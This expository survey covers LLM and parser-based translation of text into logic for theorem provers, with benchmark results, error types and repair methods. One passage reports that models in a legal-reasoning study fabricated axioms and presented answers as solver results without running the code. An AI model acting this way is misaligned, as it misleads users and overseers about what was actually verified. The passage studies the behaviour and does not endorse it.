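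SMT solvers such as Microsoft's Z3 combine logic with built-in theories of numbers and other data, so they don't need axioms for ordinary arithmetic. Given the premises and the negated conclusion, Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" if they can't all be true together, "satisfiable" with a model if they can, or "unknown". For an unsatisfiable set, it can also output an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that is already contradictory. If the Mia problem also contained the premise that Leo passed geometry, the core could list only the three original premises and the negated conclusion. If a core doesn't include the negated conclusion, the premises contradict each other, so the proof gives no support for the conclusion.

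A core doesn't show how its formulas conflict, and it may include some that aren't needed for the conflict. One problem can also have several cores, so a premise missing from one core may still be relevant.

A proof certificate records the steps of a proof. The resolution table for Mia is a simple example. To check it, a program only has to confirm that each line from 8 onwards is the result of resolving the two clauses it names. The checker doesn't search, so it can be far smaller than a prover, and a bug in the prover can't make it accept an invalid proof. The conversion from formulas to clauses needs checking as well. Coq has a proof checker built in, a small core program that checks the finished proof term however complicated the search was. A countermodel is just as easy to check, by evaluating each formula in it, but after a time-out there is neither a proof nor a countermodel to check.

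### LangPro's proofs in words

LangPro keeps the sentence's words in the proof. A CCG parser first analyses the sentence, and LangPro then converts the parse tree into a term made up of those words. "Every prover halts quickly" becomes *every prover (quickly halt)*, with no ∀ or →.

LangPro's proofs are tableaux, which are trees of statements marked true or false. Like resolution, the method starts by assuming that the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Rules then add the consequences, and when a marked statement could hold in two ways, the tree splits into a branch for each. A branch closes when it contains a contradiction, and if all branches close, LangPro has proved the entailment. To test for contradiction, it builds a second tableau that starts with the conclusion marked true.

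Many of the rules depend on monotonicity, which concerns whether a sentence entails the version made by replacing one of its phrases with a more general or more specific one. "Every dog barks loudly" entails "Every dog barks", so "every" allows a more general phrase in its second position. The same sentence also entails "Every small dog barks loudly", so "every" allows a more specific phrase in its first position. LangPro lists about 20 words with such properties.

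As an example, Abzianidze (2016) proves that "Every prover halts quickly" entails "Most tableau provers terminate". In the proof, c and d stand for individuals, and P and Q for properties.

| Branch | Statement | Marked | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1. *every prover (quickly halt)* | true | premise |
| Start | 2. *most (tableau prover) terminate* | false | conclusion, assumed false |
| A | 3. *quickly halt*, of c | true | 1 and 2 |
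| A | 4. *terminate*, of c | false | 1 and 2 |
| A | 5. *halt*, of c | true | 3 |
| A | closed | | 4 and 5: "halt" entails "terminate" |
| B | 6. *every prover*, of P | true | 1 and 2 |
| B | 7. *most (tableau prover)*, of P | false | 1 and 2 |
| B1 | 8. *prover*, of d | false | 6 and 7 |
| B1 | 9. *tableau prover*, of d | true | 6 and 7 |
| B1 | 10. *prover*, of d | true | 9 |
| B1 | closed | | 8 and 10 |
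| B2 | 11. *every*, of Q and P | true | 6 and 7 |
| B2 | 12. *most*, of Q and P | false | 6 and 7 |
| B2 | closed | | 11 and 12: "every" entails "most" |

The two sentences differ in their verbs and subjects, so if one is true and the other false, the verbs or the subjects must account for it. In branch A, the verbs do, which means that something halts quickly but doesn't terminate. LangPro drops "quickly" and closes the branch with a fact from its knowledge base, that whatever halts terminates. In branch B, the subjects do, which means that there is some property P that every prover has, but it is false that most tableau provers have it. Either some tableau prover isn't a prover (B1), which is impossible, or "every" is true in some case where "most" is false (B2), which LangPro also rules out.

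The whole proof thus rests on three claims about words: halting is terminating, a tableau prover is a prover, and "every" implies "most". Readers can question these claims without training in logic. The third is debatable, because if there are no tableau provers, "every tableau prover terminates" is true in standard logic but "most tableau provers terminate" is false. A reader who cares about that case can see that the third claim is the one to dispute.

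Abzianidze wrote most of LangPro's roughly 80 rules by hand while working through development problems. About 25 are shortcuts that combine several steps, because tableaux easily grow too large. LangPro stops after 400 rule applications by default, and if a branch is still open then, the proof counts as failed. It classified 100 problems with short everyday sentences in 3.5 seconds, using a lower limit and with the parsing already done.

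### Results on FraCaS

The FraCaS problems are the best test of what these provers do well, because they are sorted by linguistic phenomenon. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. It also includes RoBERTa, a neural model from 2019 that Haruta and colleagues tested after it had been trained on MultiNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. The last column is the score for always answering "yes".

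| Section (problems) | ccg2lambda, 2015 | LangPro, 2016 | Comparatives system, 2019 | Comparatives system, 2022 | RoBERTa | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers (74) | 77 | 93 | – | 97 | 73 | 49 |
| Plurals (33) | 67 | 73 | – | – | – | 61 |
| Adjectives (22) | 68 | 73 | 100 | 82 | 45 | 41 |
| Comparatives (31) | 48 | – | 94 | 90 | 52 | 61 |
| Verbs (8) | 62 | – | – | – | – | – |
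| Attitudes (13) | 77 | 92 | – | 92 | 69 | 62 |

The 2019 scores come from parse trees that Haruta and colleagues built by hand, so they show what the logic can do when the grammar is right. All the other pipelines in the table used automatic parsers. The 2022 system combined the answers from three parsers on 73 of the quantifier problems. Correcting the analysis of 23 words by hand raised its scores to 99% on quantifiers and 95% on adjectives.

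Comparatives show most clearly what a prover gains from the right formulas. On these, both ccg2lambda and RoBERTa did worse than a program that always answers "yes". The 2022 system reached 90% using formulas that represent degrees and a prover, Vampire, that can do arithmetic. In one problem it solved, the premises are that ITEL won more orders than APCOM lost and that APCOM lost ten, and the question is whether ITEL won at least eleven. Haruta and colleagues concede that RoBERTa's training data did not target such inferences, but argue that good training data would be hard to generate. Mikami and colleagues report that their system beat GPT-4o on Japanese comparatives, though newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o.

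LangPro's mistakes are mostly missed proofs. Abzianidze ran it on 142 problems, and it got 85% right. It produced 79 proofs, 74 of them correct, but missed 16 problems whose answer was "yes" or "no". One of the five false proofs reflects an inconsistency in FraCaS, which asks twice whether "Just one accountant attended the meeting" entails that some accountants did, and gives the answer once as "yes" and once as "no". The imbalance is greater on SICK, a larger collection of short descriptive sentences. *Solving Textual Entailment* (2020) reports that LangPro's precision there, the share of its proofs that are correct, is about 98%, while its recall, the share of provable problems it proves, is 61%.

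These results are weak evidence of how the systems would perform on new text. The developers had seen the FraCaS problems while writing their rules, and there is no separate test set. The adjective section has 22 problems, so a single answer changes its score by almost five percentage points. Most systems also skip the sections on pronouns, ellipsis and time, which contain 158 of the 346 problems. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2021), in *Applied Temporal Analysis*, were the first to run a logical system on all nine sections. Their system answered 81% of all the problems correctly and 73% of those about time, using ready-made syntax trees instead of a parser.

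The 2022 system's accuracy depends heavily on the parse trees. With the same prover and axioms, it scored 90% on comparatives using only depccg, the parser its tree corrections were designed for, 61% using only C&C and 55% using only EasyCCG.

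## How formalization errors arise, spread and are measured

A small mistake in a formula can change a prover's answer or make a proof impossible. *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2024) sorts such mistakes by their effect on the solver. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the formal language, so the solver stops. With a semantic error, the solver runs as usual but returns a wrong answer.

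### Kinds of error

The table gives an example of each common kind of error. The formulas about musicians, films and apps come from FOLIO, a collection of 487 short stories with conclusions to test and expert-written formulas. Brunello and colleagues found these errors during their 2025 study. The vacation formula comes from MALLS, a collection of about 28,000 sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) corrected this formula.

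| Error | Sentence | Wrong formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected syntax | Mia passed the algebra exam | ∃y(Algebra(y) ∧ Exam(y) ∧ Passed(mia,y) | A bracket is missing, so the solver stops |
| Wrong connective | Some musicians love music | ∃x(Musician(x) → Love(x,music)) | True if anything at all is not a musician |
| Reversed conditional | A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities | ∀x((Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x)) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x))) | No vacation can be proved relaxing |
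| Quantifier scope | If a film is directed by a person, the person is a filmmaker | ∀x∃y(DirectedBy(y,x) → Filmmaker(x)) | True if nobody directed everything |
| Swapped arguments | Mia passed the algebra exam | ∃y(Algebra(y) ∧ Exam(y) ∧ Passed(y,mia)) | The exam passed Mia |
| Dropped condition | An app is either related to YouTube or Instagram | ∀x(YouTube(x) ∨ Instagram(x)) | Everything is related to one of them, not just apps |
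| One concept under two names | Mia passed the algebra exam | ∃y(AlgebraExam(y) ∧ Passed(mia,y)) | The rule about exams doesn't apply |

A semantic error can be as small as the misplaced ∃ in the film formula. Putting the ∃ inside the "if" part gives ∀x(∃y DirectedBy(y,x) → Filmmaker(x)), which correctly means that anyone who directed something is a filmmaker.

Only the formula with the missing bracket in the table stops the solver. Solvers also reject a variable that no quantifier covers, and many reject a predicate that has one argument in one formula and two in another. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out that parsers and provers cannot detect semantic errors automatically.

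Some solvers let users declare the type, or sort, of thing each argument of a predicate must be. If Passed takes a person and then an exam, the solver rejects Passed(y,mia). Types can't catch swapped arguments in a predicate like Taught, where both arguments are people. They also give the language model more to get wrong. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), which tests language models on legal reasoning, Claude did best but made errors in about a quarter of cases, mostly sort mismatches.

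Further errors appear when a model formalizes several sentences together. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) adds omission, fabrication and contradiction to the errors that earlier researchers had found in single sentences. In the legal study, models also fabricated axioms about harm or about which obligations survive, with no basis in the source text. Some models presented an answer as the solver's without having run the code, so no proof supported it. The rate of this failure ranged from 15.3% for GPT to 52.5% for Qwen.

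### One wrong name in the Mia problem

Suppose a model translates "Mia passed the algebra exam" as ∃y(AlgebraExam(y) ∧ Passed(mia,y)) and gets everything else right. The formula is reasonable on its own, but the rule about certificates uses the predicate Exam instead of AlgebraExam.

In clause form, the prover now has AlgebraExam(a) and Passed(mia,a), but no longer has Exam(a). It derives ¬Exam(a) ∨ Certificate(c(mia,a)) but can go no further, because the clauses include no statement that anything is an exam. It also fails to prove that Mia received no certificate, so the pipeline returns "unknown".

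No warning appears because the formulas contain no logical error and leave the question open. Adding the axiom ∀y(AlgebraExam(y) → Exam(y)) would restore the proof, but someone first has to notice that it is missing. If the model had instead written Passed(mia), with only one argument, a solver that checks the number of arguments would have stopped and identified the predicate.

FOLIO's expert-written formulas contain the same kind of mistake. In a story about a school club, one formula says that inactive and disinterested members chaperone "highSchoolDances", and another says that members who chaperone "highSchoolDance" are not students at the school. A prover treats the two spellings as different names, so it can't conclude that the inactive members aren't students.

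Solvers differ in whether they catch a stray plural. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, write that "Jompuses" in place of "Jompus" will cause an error. This is true if the solver requires every predicate to be declared and the model declares only one of the two names. McGinness and Baumgartner treat such plurals as semantic errors because their solver accepted them.

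### Wrong attachment

Parsers made silent errors long before language models did. A classic case is a phrase that could belong to more than one part of the sentence. In "Mia saw a student with a telescope", either Mia used the telescope or the student had it. In event notation, the two readings differ in one condition:

- Mia used it: ∃e∃y∃z(see(e) ∧ subj(e)=mia ∧ obj(e)=y ∧ student(y) ∧ telescope(z) ∧ with(e,z))
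- The student had it: ∃e∃y∃z(see(e) ∧ subj(e)=mia ∧ obj(e)=y ∧ student(y) ∧ telescope(z) ∧ with(y,z))

A solver accepts both readings. If the parser picks the wrong one, the prover may fail to show that a student had a telescope, or may prove it when it isn't true.

Learned parsers make similar mistakes. Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, trained T5-Base, a small language model, on formulas from ccg2lambda. For the test sentence "A rock is being climbed by a person with a rope, which is pink", the correct formula makes the person the climber and links the rope to the person. T5-Base linked the rope to the climbing and left out who climbed. In a sentence about a man and a woman sitting on a bench, it left out where the woman sat. In another, it gave "mechanical" and "bull" different variables, so the formula described a bull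 and a separate mechanical thing.

### How errors spread

Suppose a conclusion depends on eight sentences, and the system translates each correctly with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the probability that all eight translations are correct is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

| Chance that one sentence is right | All 4 right | All 8 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
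| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

For a 95% chance of getting all eight right, the system would need about 99.4% on each sentence.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. One confusing passage can cause several errors, which concentrates them in fewer texts and leaves more texts without any. If each of eight sentences has a 5% chance of error, the chance that all eight are correct is between 0.60 and 0.95, however the errors cluster. The calculation also assumes that the proof needs every sentence. A mistake in an irrelevant premise often does no harm, unless it makes that premise strong enough to prove something false.

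Eight formulas can each be a fair translation and still fail as a set because their names don't match, as with AlgebraExam and Exam. A formula is therefore right only if it also uses the same names as the others, which a test on isolated sentences doesn't measure.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

Wrong formulas can still lead to right answers, because a mistake that blocks a proof produces "unknown", which is sometimes correct. If the question is whether Mia passed the geometry exam, the AlgebraExam version scores as well as a perfect formalization. On a test where a third of the answers are "unknown", a system whose formulas never connect into a proof would still get that third right.

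Errors can also cancel out. If a model swaps the arguments of Passed in both the rule and the fact about Mia, the proof still works. An axiom that is too strong can also support a true conclusion. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) warns that axioms with wrong quantifiers may still prove a theorem, and gives "all animals are mammals" as an example of a claim to avoid. A prover could use that axiom to conclude correctly that a dog is a mammal.

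FOLIO counted a model's formalization as correct if the prover's result matched the label. This lets the model choose its own vocabulary. But as Brunello and colleagues noted in 2025, a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model mistranslated one sentence or all of them.

### Execution rate and execution accuracy

Researchers who run a solver on a model's formulas usually report two figures. The execution rate is the share of formalizations the solver accepts. Execution accuracy is the share of accepted formalizations that give the correct answer. Multiplying the two gives overall accuracy, the share of all problems the system gets right.

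Lam and colleagues measured how much these figures depend on the solver. They gave four language models one worked example each and had them write formulas for Z3, for the resolution prover Prover9 and for Pyke, a program that applies if-then rules. There was no repair step, and rejected formulas earned no credit. These were the results for GPT-4o, the best of the four models:

| Solver | Problems | Right answer | Wrong answer | Rejected |
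|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 1,600 | 73.5% | 0.8% | 25.7% |
| Prover9 | 1,600 | 93.4% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Pyke | 1,400 | 85.5% | 14.4% | 0.1% |

Z3 rejected a quarter of the formalizations but gave almost no wrong answers. Pyke accepted nearly everything and was wrong on one problem in seven, even though its total excludes the hardest collection, FOLIO, which its rules could not express. Z3's failures are easier to handle for users who rely on the answers, because they can see when it fails.

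Execution accuracy, the share of accepted formalizations that yield the correct answer, has to be read together with the share the solver accepts. On FOLIO, Z3 accepted 40% of GPT-4o's formalizations with 90% execution accuracy, so it solved 36% of all the problems. Prover9 accepted 84% with 79% execution accuracy and solved 66.5%. Z3's execution accuracy may have been higher simply because the formalizations it accepted were of easier problems.

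The models in this experiment are now old, and some of their failures had little to do with logic. When Lam and colleagues reran an earlier experiment that used GPT-3.5 with Z3, the execution rate fell from 99% to 20% because the model had stopped closing a bracket.

*Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) compared four formal languages across seven models. On two collections of generated puzzles, average overall accuracy was 65% with standard first-order notation, 60% with the notation of the Python library NLTK, 54% with answer set programming (a language of rules) and 46% with Pyke. Formulas in standard notation and NLTK are both passed to Prover9 and differ only in how they are written, but the five-point gap between them could be due to chance.

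The averages hide large differences between models. Llama-8B averaged 55% with NLTK and 7% with answer set programming. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 21% in standard notation when Beiser and colleagues limited its output to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), which cut off its answers. It averaged 85% when they allowed ten times as many tokens.

The choice of language also affects what the accepted formulas mean. In *Making LLMs Reason?*, Beiser and Penz (2025) compared prompts for Pyke and answer set programming and found that execution accuracy differed by up to 49 percentage points, depending on how much extra information the prompt gave. They argue that meaningful names help, since a model gets more information from Rains → WetStreet than from p1 → p2.

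### Why overlap scores mislead

A more direct test compares the model's formula with a reference formula. If both use the same vocabulary, a solver can check whether they are equivalent. This test gives no partial credit, so many researchers have used scores that measure how similar two formulas are.

MALLS's creators proposed one called the logical equivalence (LE) score. In their 2025 study, Brunello and colleagues work through an example for the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country":

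- Reference: ∀x((Country(x) ∧ InEU(x)) → EUCountry(x))
- Candidate: ∀y(CountryInEU(y) → EUCountry(y))

Both are good translations, but the candidate uses one predicate where the reference uses two. To compute the score, a program first matches InEU with CountryInEU and EUCountry with itself, leaving Country unmatched. It then ignores the quantifiers, tries every combination of true and false, and counts how often the two formulas agree.

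| Country (no partner) | InEU / CountryInEU | EUCountry | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| true | false | true | true | true |
| true | true | false | false | false |
| true | true | true | true | true |

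The reference and candidate formulas agree in seven of eight rows, so the candidate scores only 0.875 even though it is correct. They disagree in the third row. In the reference, that row describes something in the EU that is not a country, such as a city. In the candidate, it describes a country in the EU that isn't an EU country, which is impossible. The disagreement comes entirely from treating InEU and CountryInEU as the same predicate.

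The LE score can also be too high. Changing ∀ to ∃ in the reference produces a very different claim, but the pair still gets a perfect LE score of 1 because the method ignores quantifiers. BLEU, a machine translation score that counts shared sequences of symbols, gives the correct candidate only about 0.18, mainly because its names differ from those in the reference.

These distortions can hide differences between models. On sentences from a logic course, o3-mini's formulas were equivalent to the reference 94% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 84%, but their average LE scores were 0.94 and 0.93.

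### Graph matching against proof

Funakura and colleagues tested another popular score, graph matching, which breaks two formulas into small statements and measures how many they share. They also used the prover Vampire to check whether each formula entailed the other. They trained two T5 models on 2,392 examples and gave three GPT models five examples each in the prompt. The test set contained 2,580 sentences.

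| Model | Overlap score | Share proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 0.752 | 0.439 |
| T5-Base | 0.880 | 0.689 |
| GPT-4o | 0.816 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.733 | 0.474 |
| GPT-5 | 0.803 | 0.514 |

The two measures rank some models differently. GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-5 on overlap but produces fewer equivalent formulas, and the order of T5-Small and GPT-4.1 also reverses between the two measures.

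Two candidate formulas can get the same overlap score even when only one of them entails its reference. If the reference means "something jumps" and the candidate means "something jumps high", the score is 0.5. The candidate adds a detail but still entails the reference. The score is also 0.5 if the reference makes someone the eater and the candidate makes them the thing eaten, although neither formula entails the other.

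The proof-based figures probably understate how accurately the GPT models captured the sentences' meaning. Funakura and colleagues gave the models naming conventions but no list of predicates, so a formula failed if it used "loud" instead of "loudly". They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. For T5-Base, they had GPT-4o label the errors in 771 formulas that the solver could read but that were not equivalent to the reference. Wrong numbers of quantifiers and wrong predicate names accounted for 82% of the labels.

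The reference formulas are not fully reliable either. They came from ccg2lambda, and Funakura and colleagues kept those that led the prover to the right answer, but wrong formulas can also do that. For example, the reference formula for the man and woman on "the bench" introduces a bench for each of them without stating that the two benches are the same.

### Errors in the reference formulas

A comparison with a reference is reliable only if the reference is correct. In their 2026 audit, Brunello and colleagues checked 275 items from FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 from MALLS's test set. Two reviewers with training in logic each examined half of the items, checked each other's work and settled disagreements by discussion. The audit also included, as a control, 213 items from logic exercises that instructors had already validated.

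| | FOLIO | MALLS | Logic exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference formula | 42.5% | 42% | 0% |
| – syntactic error | 10.5% | 3% | 0% |
| – semantic error | 32.0% | 39% | 0% |
| Ambiguous sentence | 17.8% | 51% | 8.4% |

Many of the errors in MALLS may come from the guidelines given to the human checkers who reviewed its test set. The guidelines allowed either ∀ or ∃ when a sentence contained no explicit word such as "every" or "some". For example, they allowed ∃x(Turtle(x) ∧ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)) for "A turtle has a shell and can swim", which turns a general statement about turtles into a claim about at least one turtle.

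A sentence counted as ambiguous if, even with the vocabulary fixed, it allowed several defensible formulas that were not equivalent. "Some pets are not mammals" could require one such pet or at least two. "Either monkeys or birds" may or may not rule out being both. A model's formula is marked wrong if it follows a different reading from the reference answer, even though it is defensible.

Researchers can misjudge formulas too. For "Marvin cannot be from Earth and from Mars", GPT-3.5 wrote the equivalent of ¬(FromEarth(marvin) ∧ FromMars(marvin)). This formula rules out only that Marvin is from both planets, which is what the sentence most naturally means. Lam and colleagues count it as an error, incorrectly stating that it entails that Marvin is from neither planet.

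In the audit, each model received the vocabulary, and a translation counted as correct only if it was equivalent to the reference. Correcting the references changed the models' scores considerably.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

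On FOLIO, the gains range from 11 to 23 percentage points. Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini also grew from 2.5 points to almost 13, so the errors had hidden most of the difference between the models. Better references may not explain all of the gain, because the models also received a corrected vocabulary, which may have made the task easier. On unambiguous items alone, Gemma reached 83% on FOLIO and 94% on MALLS.

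### What this does to older results

The audit found errors in over 40% of FOLIO items, while in the 2025 study o3-mini matched 80% of FOLIO's formulas when it had the vocabulary. Both results can be true because the studies used different units. The 2025 study scored single sentences. The audit treated a whole story, about six sentences long, as one item and counted it as wrong if any sentence was wrong. Brunello and colleagues estimate that the 275 items contain about 640 sentences. If each of the 117 wrong items has just one bad sentence, about 82% of the reference formulas are right.

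On that estimate, a perfect translator would also score about 82%, so o3-mini may have been close to the highest possible score. But it probably made a fair number of real mistakes too. In the 2025 study, Brunello and colleagues examined 302 sentences on which both o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini failed in every run, and found a clearly wrong reference for only 93, though other references were imprecise.

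The same study also tested whether the good scores could come from memorized formulas. Models had to pick the best translation of a sentence from the original formula and up to eight altered versions, each with one change to a connective, quantifier or negation. o3-mini chose correctly for nearly all the logic-course sentences and 95% of those from FOLIO. In a harder test, models had to rank the correct formula and an equivalent one at the top and two negations of it at the bottom. o3-mini succeeded on 89% of the logic-course sentences and 82% of the FOLIO sentences, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 32% and 44%. Memorization is a poor explanation for o3-mini's results because a program generated the altered formulas for the test.

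These findings help explain why early papers disagreed about GPT-4. The FOLIO paper reported about 52% accuracy without examples, while the MALLS paper reported a score of around 80%. The MALLS figure is an LE score, which ignores quantifiers. The FOLIO figure depends on getting whole stories right. If a story has six premises and a conclusion, and the prover needs all seven formulas, 91% accuracy on each formula would give about 52% on the story. This calculation is rough, since wrong formulas sometimes give right answers, but it shows that a model can translate sentences well and still score low on stories.

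The early tests also required models to invent their own predicates. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) measured the effect of this on a smaller model, Flan-T5-XXL, which reached 55% accuracy without a list of predicates and 70% with an imperfect one.

The wrong reference formulas do not affect older results for systems like LINC, which are scored by comparing their final answers with FOLIO's labels. But the audit also corrected 17 of those labels, about 8%. A perfect system would therefore score only about 92% on the original labels, and differences of a few points between systems are hard to interpret. When Z3 was run on FOLIO's own formulas, its answer differed from the official label 18% of the time, although FOLIO's creators had used a prover to filter out such mismatches.

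## Catching and repairing wrong formalizations

Test collections come with labels or reference formulas, but new texts don't. To catch a mistake in formalizing a new text, a system has to compare its formula with something else, such as the rules of the formal language, other attempts at the same sentence, or a translation of the formula back into English. The comparison determines which errors the system can find.

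### Repairing parse trees

In a grammar-based pipeline, a wrong tree is more likely to block a proof than to create a false one. One remedy is to run several parsers, try to prove the conclusion from each parser's formulas, and accept any proof. This can work because different parsers make different mistakes, and one good set of trees is enough. Haruta and colleagues' 2022 system combined the answers from three parsers. Combining parsers doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, and it lets false proofs accumulate, since one parser's misreading is enough to produce one.

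Another remedy is to make the parse trees for the premise and the conclusion agree. *Consistent CCG Parsing over Multiple Sentences for Improved Logical Reasoning* (Yoshikawa, Mineshima and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "A man is exercising" and "There is a man exercising". Parsers often misread the second sentence by taking "man" as a modifier of "exercising". The resulting formula describes one thing that is both a man and an exercise, so the prover can't derive it from the first sentence.

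Yoshikawa and colleagues' method parses the two sentences jointly. The parser scores every possible category for every word. The method adds a bonus when a word that occurs in both sentences gets the same category in each, and a smaller bonus when the categories differ only in details such as verb form. The program parses each sentence, separately works out the most consistent categories, and adjusts the scores wherever the parses and those categories disagree. It repeats this up to 500 times. In the example, the categories in the clear sentence help the parser find the right reading of the ambiguous one.

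The gains were small. On SICK, the share of provable problems that ccg2lambda proved rose from 60.0% to 62.2%, with almost no loss of precision, and the newer of two LangPro versions gained 0.1 points of accuracy. On a Japanese collection, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 71.3%. However, ccg2lambda had reached 75.0% there with another parser, possibly because its developers had written the Japanese templates around that parser's output.

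Joint parsing can also introduce errors. In one pair, "eat" had an object only in the premise, so it needed a different category in each sentence, but the bonus made the parser assign the same one in both. The bonus also applies when the parser misreads a word the same way in both sentences.

### Feedback from the solver

The most common repair with language models is to return the solver's error message to the model and ask for a correction, repeating this until the solver accepts the formula or the system reaches a limit. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues also describe preventing such errors by letting the model choose only symbols that keep the formula grammatical. Both methods check the formula against the rules of the formal language, but not against the sentence it is supposed to translate.

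*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of error messages on AR-LSAT, a set of 230 multiple-choice puzzles from the American law school admission test. GPT-4o wrote one program per puzzle for the Z3 solver.

| Repair rounds allowed | Programs that ran | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 36.5% |

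A third round got slightly more programs to run, but accuracy fell back to its starting level. Some of that variation may be due to chance. In every row, more than half of the programs that ran did not give the right answer.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, found a similar gap on a much larger task. They had models translate a logic textbook into Lean, a language in which a computer checks definitions and proofs. In one version of the task, the model had to formalize a whole subsection at once. An agentic loop, which let the model compile and revise its work over up to 64 turns, raised the share of submissions that compiled but not the share that were correct, which stayed below 10% for every model.

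On single textbook items, the loop improved results modestly, and the best models reached 20.3%. These scores are probably too low, because a submission passed only if a program could match it to the reference formalization. But most single-item submissions that compiled but failed had the right form and an expression whose meaning differed from the reference, an error compilers don't report.

A solver can provide some feedback about meaning by testing whether all the formulas can be true together. Suppose the text about Mia also mentions Leo, a student who received no certificate. If a model leaves the exam out of the certificate rule, the rule implies that every student received a certificate, which contradicts the facts about Leo. An unsatisfiable core would list the rule and the two facts about Leo, and the system could prompt the model to revise them. Brunello and colleagues describe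 this use of cores in their survey.

The core doesn't show which of the three formulas is wrong. If the text doesn't mention Leo, there is no contradiction and the bad rule passes the check. Mismatched names such as AlgebraExam and Exam also pass, because formulas that share no predicates can hardly conflict. When the text contradicts itself, a faithful formalization fails the check, and any "repair" makes it less faithful.

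### Enforcing one vocabulary

*NL2UNIFOL* (Magnini, Liga and Pasetto, 2026) addresses mismatched names. A model translates each sentence separately, and a program then merges names that seem to mean the same thing. For each predicate, the program writes a short description of the arguments it takes across all the formulas. A small neural network turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. The program scores pairs of predicates by combining this similarity with similarity of spelling, which counts for a tenth of the score. It does not merge predicates with different numbers of arguments. It links pairs that score above 0.9 and replaces every name in a linked group with the most frequent one. Because links can form chains, two names can be merged without being similar to each other.

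Renaming predicates reduced their number from 1,170 to 863 in 748 MALLS sentences about food and nutrition. The three researchers then judged each of the 307 replacements. They found 46% valid and 25% severely wrong, including six in which the new name meant the opposite of the old one. Most of the others lost or added detail.

Losing detail can lead a prover to a false conclusion. Replacing AlgebraExam with Exam repairs the proof that Mia received a certificate. But if GeometryExam also becomes Exam, the prover will derive from her algebra result that she passed the geometry exam. Adding the axiom that algebra exams are exams, instead of replacing the predicates, avoids this problem.

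### Voting, and pruning before the vote

Another approach, used in LINC, is to formalize the same problem several times and vote on the answer. This works if the right formalizations agree while the wrong ones lead to many different answers. On AR-LSAT, Ni and colleagues found that adding more samples soon stopped helping. With GPT-4o, their imitation of LINC's voting got 38% right with one sample and 45% with either ten or twenty.

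Their own method, Draft-and-Prune, changes both how the system produces samples and which of them may vote:

1. The model drafts a plan in ordinary language, listing the things in the puzzle, the values they can take and how each condition should become a constraint. Random sampling makes the plans differ.
2. The model writes a program that follows the plan, this time without randomness, which keeps syntax errors down.
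3. If the program doesn't run, the model gets up to two rounds of error messages.
4. The solver tests every answer option against the program.
5. The system discards the program unless exactly one option passes.
6. The remaining programs vote.

With twenty plans per puzzle, GPT-4 solved 45.1% of the puzzles without the fifth step and 78.4% with it. The step works because a dropped constraint often lets several options pass, and an overly strong constraint often rules out all of them. With GPT-4o, 39% of individual programs led to the right answer, but for 84% of the puzzles at least one of the twenty did. Each puzzle took about 125,000 tokens.

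The newer model Kimi-K2.5 gained nothing from the method. It got 95.7% right with an ordinary chain of thought and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune.

Pruning also depends on knowing in advance that exactly one option is right. This is true in an exam, but a question about whether a contract permits a payment comes with no such list of options. If the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "unknown", every consistent set of formulas gives exactly one of them, even if it represents the text badly. Pruning could then remove only contradictory sets. It made no difference on ProofWriter, a collection of generated puzzles with these three answers, although accuracy was already 98% without it.

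Ni and colleagues also examined 50 puzzles on which GPT-4o failed. In 24 of them, no program survived, so the system gave no answer and the failure was visible. In the other 26, the user would see a confident wrong answer, either because only wrong programs survived (13 cases) or because wrong programs outvoted right ones (13 cases).

### Choosing between candidates with a counterexample

In *Divide and Translate*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024) compare formulas instead of answers. Their system, CLOVER, has a model find the simplest clause in a sentence, translate it, and add the other parts one at a time. Since a model can split a sentence in several ways, CLOVER collects several candidate formulas and uses a solver to group those that are logically equivalent. The simplest way to choose a formula is to take one from the largest group.

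Ryu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes repeat the same wrong translation, which then wins the vote, so they added a second method. When two candidates are not equivalent, the solver can produce a situation in which one is true and the other false. CLOVER describes this situation to the language model, which judges whether it fits the original sentence. This judgment eliminates one candidate, and CLOVER compares the remaining one with the next.

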